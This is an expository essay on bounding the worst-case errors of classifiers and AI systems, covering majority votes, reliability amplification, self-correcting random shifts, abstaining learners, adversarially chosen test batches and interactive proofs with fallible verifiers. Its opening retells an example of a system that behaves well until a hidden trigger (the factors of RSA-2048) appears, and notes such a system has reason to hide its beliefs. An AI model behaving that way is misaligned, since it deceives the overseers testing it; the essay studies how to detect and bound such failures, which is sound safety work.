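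In Christiano's harder example, which the essay retells, a system behaves well until a message contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors are not publicly known. The system can recognize the factors by multiplying them. If $D$ fills the relevant part of the message with 1,024 random bits, the chance of hitting one of the factors is about $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would then look harmless, and training the system to reduce the estimate would have no noticeable effect. Once someone publishes the factors, they could appear in ordinary messages, so $M$ would be close to $10^{308}$ and the bound $M\mu$ would be useless. The tester can't fix this by giving the factors more weight in $D$, because the tester doesn't know them.

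*Estimating tail risk in neural networks* acknowledges that its methods would miss such a system. The group hopes eventually to understand the input distribution as well as the system does. If the system expects to see the factors one day, the estimate should then include that expectation. The essay objects that this means extracting a belief the system has reason to hide, an older unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge, and that it is unclear how tracking distributions through a network would help solve it.

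Christiano's cheating adversary wouldn't need the factors if it could directly set the internal signal that means "these factors are correct" and observe what the system did next. Someone would first have to find that signal, or train the system against every internal state that might play the same role.

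## Building classifiers whose worst case can be bounded

When nobody can bound a classifier's worst case, an engineer can sometimes build a system around it that has a provable bound. The system might take a majority vote, shift its inputs at random, decline to answer, or require a proof with each answer. Each design either relies on an assumption that tests of the classifier can't confirm or leaves some inputs unanswered.

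### Majority votes

Suppose the message filter labels each message 11 times, with fresh random draws, and returns the more common label. If a single run is wrong with probability $p$, the vote is wrong when at least six runs are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

| Kind of message | Error of one run | Error of 11 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Full of slang | 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
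| Mixing several languages | 0.05 | 0.000006 |
| In a home-made code | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average over the traffic | 0.0024 | 0.000075 |

The average error falls by a factor of about 31, but the worst-case error probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75. With 101 votes, the worst case would be 0.98. Voting makes the model's most likely label even more likely, so it reduces an error probability below 1/2 and increases one above 1/2. As the number of votes grows, the result approaches that of turning sampling off.

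Voting can therefore only improve a worst-case bound that we already have. If we have proved that $p(x) \leq 0.1$ for every input, 11 votes lower the bound to about 0.0003. With a starting bound of 0.4, it takes about 555 votes to guarantee an error probability below one in a million. BPP algorithms have a starting bound of 1/3 by definition, but ordinary training of a neural network doesn't provide one.

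Votes from one trained model correct only the errors that come from sampling. All 11 runs use the same weights, so if training caused the model to misinterpret a coded message, every run shares that error. A vote of separately trained models can also correct errors that come from training. In the earlier example, each training run produces a filter that gets one random message out of 1,000 wrong. A vote of 11 such filters fails on a message only if at least six of them get it wrong. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 messages is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. But this calculation assumes that the filters make their mistakes independently. If the training data contained no coded messages, all 11 filters might fail on them.

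The computer scientist Boaz Barak has compared the reliability of neural networks and randomized algorithms. Running a randomized algorithm $k$ times and taking a vote reduces its error exponentially, to roughly $e^{-k/10}$, so about 70 runs reduce it to 0.001. Using $k$ times as much computation to build a neural network has reduced its error only in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a thousandfold reduction would take a million times the computation. The gap is even wider for worst-case claims, because the algorithm's guarantee holds for every input, while the network's error is an average.

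In the same discussion, another participant replied that people are unreliable too, but become highly reliable by consulting each other and following procedures that catch mistakes. Barak agreed that AI systems could put more effort into questions where mistakes matter, but did not know of any method that would make their errors fall exponentially.

### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a version of voting for AI agents, which he called *reliability amplification*. He meant it to accompany a plan for combining many weak agents into a more capable one. If a task needs ten agents and each has a 1% chance of behaving badly, the combination can fail almost 10% of the time, and repeating the process raises the failure rate further.

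Christiano's scheme draws three agents at random, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an action. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent is bad with probability 0.01, two or more are bad with probability about 0.0003, and exactly one is bad with probability about 0.029. Choosing a proposal at random when exactly one agent is bad would bring the total failure probability back to 0.01, so the scheme helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals better than chance.

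Christiano acknowledged several difficulties:

- There may be many good answers. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and good agents can't recognize each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the error below 1%. A classifier with one correct label per input avoids this problem.
- A bad agent that is much more capable than the others may talk them into a harmful choice.
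- In a task with many steps, choosing one agent's first action may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands.
- Time spent on debate leaves less time for the task itself.

The most important objection for the worst case, raised by a reader, is that the scheme assumes agents have a small chance of failure on any given input. If they are very likely to fail on some question, the scheme makes failure there even more likely. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

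### Self-correction by random shifts

For some mathematical functions, an engineer can obtain the starting bound that voting needs. Suppose the correct answer is a *linear* function $f$, which means that $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$, and that all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. A deterministic program $P$ computes $f$ correctly on all but a share $\delta$ of the inputs. To find $f(x)$:

1. Pick $r$ uniformly at random from all possible inputs.
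2. Run $P$ on $x + r$ and on $r$.
3. Return $P(x+r) - P(r)$.

Adding a fixed $x$ only rearranges the possible inputs, so $x + r$ is uniformly distributed, just as $r$ is. Each of the two runs therefore meets an input on which $P$ is wrong with probability $\delta$, and the chance that at least one does is at most $2\delta$. If neither does, the result is $f(x+r) - f(r) = f(x)$. Nothing in the argument depends on $x$, so

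$$\Pr_r[P(x+r) - P(r) \neq f(x)] \leq 2\delta \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For example, suppose $f(x) = 5x$ modulo 101 and the program is wrong only at $x = 17$. Its worst-case error probability is 1. With the random shift, the result is wrong for at most two of the 101 values of $r$, so the worst case falls to about 0.02. A vote of 11 such calculations lowers it to about one in 40 million.

Here, unusually, random testing gives an upper bound on the worst case. If 300 uniformly random tests find no error, then with 95% confidence $\delta$ is at most 0.01 and the shifted calculation has an error probability of at most 0.02 on every input.

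The method extends to polynomials. A polynomial of degree $d$ has only one variable when restricted to a line through $x$ in a random direction $r$, so its values at $x+r, x+2r, \dots, x+(d+1)r$ determine its value at $x$. If the prime is larger than $d+1$, each of these points is uniformly distributed, so the error is at most $(d+1)\delta$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the same idea to defend against backdoors.

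The method needs a random change that turns any input into a typical one, and a known rule for recovering the original answer. Most learned tasks have no such pair. Adding random numbers to a message's characters produces gibberish, whose label can't be used to recover the message's label. Rewording the message usually preserves its label, but a coded message usually stays coded when reworded, so the filter's error may stay at 0.60.

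Forcing a task into this form doesn't help much either. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) mentions a standard construction that extends any database of yes-or-no answers to a low-degree polynomial. For messages of 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, the degree could be as high as 4,000, so $\delta$ would have to be below about 1 in 8,000 to bring the error under 1/2. Worse, the classifier would have to learn the polynomial's values at points that correspond to no message, and calculating even one of them can require the correct label of every possible message.

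### Abstaining when the data leave doubt

A classifier can also avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Allowing this means adding "don't know" to the specification's correct outputs for every input. A classifier that always abstains then has a worst-case error probability of 0, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often it abstains.

*Reliable learning*, which Rivest and Sloan introduced in 1988, assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes the best possible learner of this kind. It keeps every rule in the class that fits all the training examples and answers only when all of those rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so every answer is correct, even if an adversary chooses the input.

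Suppose each message has a score between 0 and 1, and the policy forbids messages above an unknown threshold. If the highest allowed training example scores 0.48 and the lowest forbidden one scores 0.51, the learner abstains only on scores between them. With 999 examples whose scores are uniformly distributed, this gap is about 0.002 wide on average. Other classes of classifiers can require far more examples. Even for rectangles with uniformly distributed data, guaranteeing no errors and few abstentions can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

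Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the learner must abstain whenever two rules in its class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the new input. With a flexible class, it may therefore have to abstain on almost every input. A large neural network, for example, can usually fit the same training data with either label on a new input.

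Their remedy is to state how complicated the true rule would have to be for the answer to be wrong. Suppose training messages with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are allowed, and those with 0.7 and 0.8 are forbidden. A rule that switches once between "allowed" and "forbidden" can fit these data, but any rule that fits them and also forbids a message with a score of 0.15 has to switch at least three times. So "allowed" is correct for that message if the true rule switches fewer than three times. Someone still has to justify this limit, and the general method has to solve a new optimization problem for each input.

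Kanade and Thaler's *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) defines *fully reliable learning*, which drops the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Two rules from the class can be combined into a classifier that answers only where they agree. The learner must have an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ and abstain at most $\varepsilon$ more often than the error-free combination that abstains least. But this limits only the average error, so the learner could still be wrong every time on a rare input.

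### When an adversary chooses the test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs without requiring zero errors. The learner receives $n$ labeled training examples and then a batch of $n$ unlabeled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen with full knowledge of the trained classifier. It decides which inputs to reject only after seeing the batch:

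1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat from step 2 until no such rule exists.

The true rule is always a candidate in step 2, so the search can pick it whenever $h$ is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. The procedure therefore stops only when $h$ is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. It stops within $1/\varepsilon$ rounds because each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch.

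The guarantee depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner makes errors on at most a share

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d \log_2 (2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

of the test batch, whatever the adversary put in it. The learner would also reject at most a share $\varepsilon$ of a fresh batch from the training distribution. With $d = 10$ and a million examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 2%. With $d$ equal to a million, as it might be for a large network, the same guarantee would take about 190 billion labeled examples and as many test inputs.

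If the adversary replaces a share $s$ of an ordinary batch, the learner may reject up to $s + \varepsilon$ of the batch. If all the inputs are new, the learner may reject everything. If the labels are noisy, so that even the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to $\eta$, no learner can always keep both the error rate and the rate of unnecessary rejections below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% for $\eta = 1\%$.

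This guarantee doesn't bound the worst case, because the learner adapts to each batch. If the classifier were fixed, an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution would imply that $p(x) \leq \varepsilon$ for every $x$. But if an adversary fills the batch with copies of one mislabeled message, the learner detects the cluster and rejects it. If the same message appears once in a batch of a million, the learner may misclassify it every time.

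The researchers tested the repetition attack on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each to the test batch. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain, failed on these copies. It does not use the rest of the batch to determine which inputs to reject. A simplified version of the new method, which trains a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

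### Answers that come with a proof

A system can also abstain whenever it fails to prove that its answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024; later published as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*) describes how to train models to convince a *verifier*, a fast program that people write by hand and analyze mathematically. The verifier may ask the model questions before it accepts or rejects an answer, an exchange called an *interactive proof*.

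The verifier's *soundness error* $s$ is an upper bound on the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, for every input, every wrong answer and every strategy a model might use, even with unlimited computing power. So if the system gives only answers that the verifier accepts, its worst-case error probability is at most $s$, even if the model contains an undetectable backdoor. If the system can retry after a rejection, for up to $k$ attempts in total, the bound becomes $ks$.

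Amit and colleagues use *verifiability* to mean how often a model proves its answers, averaged over a distribution of inputs. A model with a verifiability of 96% leaves 4% of inputs from that distribution without a proven answer, but it might fail on every input of some particular kind.

Their experiment used a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that $1 \times 212 - 1 \times 159 = 53$. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides this difference, so none is larger than 53. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so $s = 0$.

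| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | — |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

These figures come from 1,000 pairs of numbers that the model had not seen in training. The model trained only on answers was right most often, but a user could not tell which 0.2% of its answers were wrong. The best proving model and the verifier together let no wrong answers through, but they withhold 4% of answers, most of them correct. Training on rewards took more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. An ordinary program can find greatest common divisors quickly, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers.

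### Language models as provers

Some interactive proofs need several rounds. Suppose a model's output states that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that relabeling the points of one can't produce the other. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and shows the result to the model, which must identify the network it came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful model can always identify the right one. If they are the same, each answer is right with probability 1/2, so a false claim survives 23 rounds with probability $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million.

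In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 100 tasks with formal verifiers, each with a soundness error of at most $2^{-23}$. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 tasks on average and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On the 40 tasks with multi-round proofs, Sol passed 21 and Terra passed 9. The researchers chose tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so these rates don't describe typical problems. Many failures had little to do with the mathematics, since 44% of Sol's failed multi-round attempts and 58% of Terra's included mistakes in following the protocol or using tools. Such failures reduce the number of tasks passed, but they don't weaken the guarantee that the verifiers almost never accept false claims.

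All these tasks have precise mathematical definitions, whereas the message filter's policy depends on human judgment. Chen and colleagues study calculations that consult such judgment many times, and look for proofs that need far fewer consultations. They show that this is possible if the result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the judgments change. A rating based on the average quality of a contract's clauses might meet this condition, but the claim that no clause is harmful doesn't, because changing one judgment can reverse it. In one version of the proof, secure against provers with limited computing power, the verifier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ judgments.

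### When the verifier makes mistakes

The verifier may be a person who misreads evidence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze this case with the example of a conference organizer who checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet $J$ requirements, and the organizer repeatedly picks one at random to check. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check misses it with probability at most $q = 1 - 1/J$. If the organizer performs each check correctly with probability at least $c$, the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

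$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The organizer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. With 20 requirements and $c = 0.9$, $\bar{q}$ is 0.955, and requiring 66 passes in a row keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. But the organizer's mistakes can also make a true claim fail. The chance that the organizer performs all 66 checks correctly may be as low as $0.9^{66}$, or about 0.1%, so the method gives almost no guarantee that a true claim will be accepted. With $c = 0.999$, 59 passes are enough, and a true claim is accepted at least 94% of the time if the model always supplies the right evidence.

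The value of $c$ must hold for every response the model might give, including one designed to confuse the organizer, so it is a worst-case claim about a person. Zhang and colleagues assume this claim holds. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so they do not estimate $c$ for people.

A trained verifier has a similar problem. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives conditions under which a learned verifier accepts no false reasoning on most problems from a distribution, though the verifier may accept false reasoning on the rest. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that, for some classes of verifier with VC dimension $d$, a verifier that only imitates $m$ expert examples must either reject a fixed share of correct reasoning or accept false reasoning at a rate of at least about $d/m$. Correcting the verifier on the situations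 its own decisions lead to can lower this rate to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Neither rate is zero, and both apply to problems drawn from a fixed distribution. A learned verifier is a classifier that labels answers "accept" or "reject", so a worst-case bound for the whole system requires a worst-case bound for the verifier. A second language model that checks the message filter's labels might misread the same coded messages as the filter.
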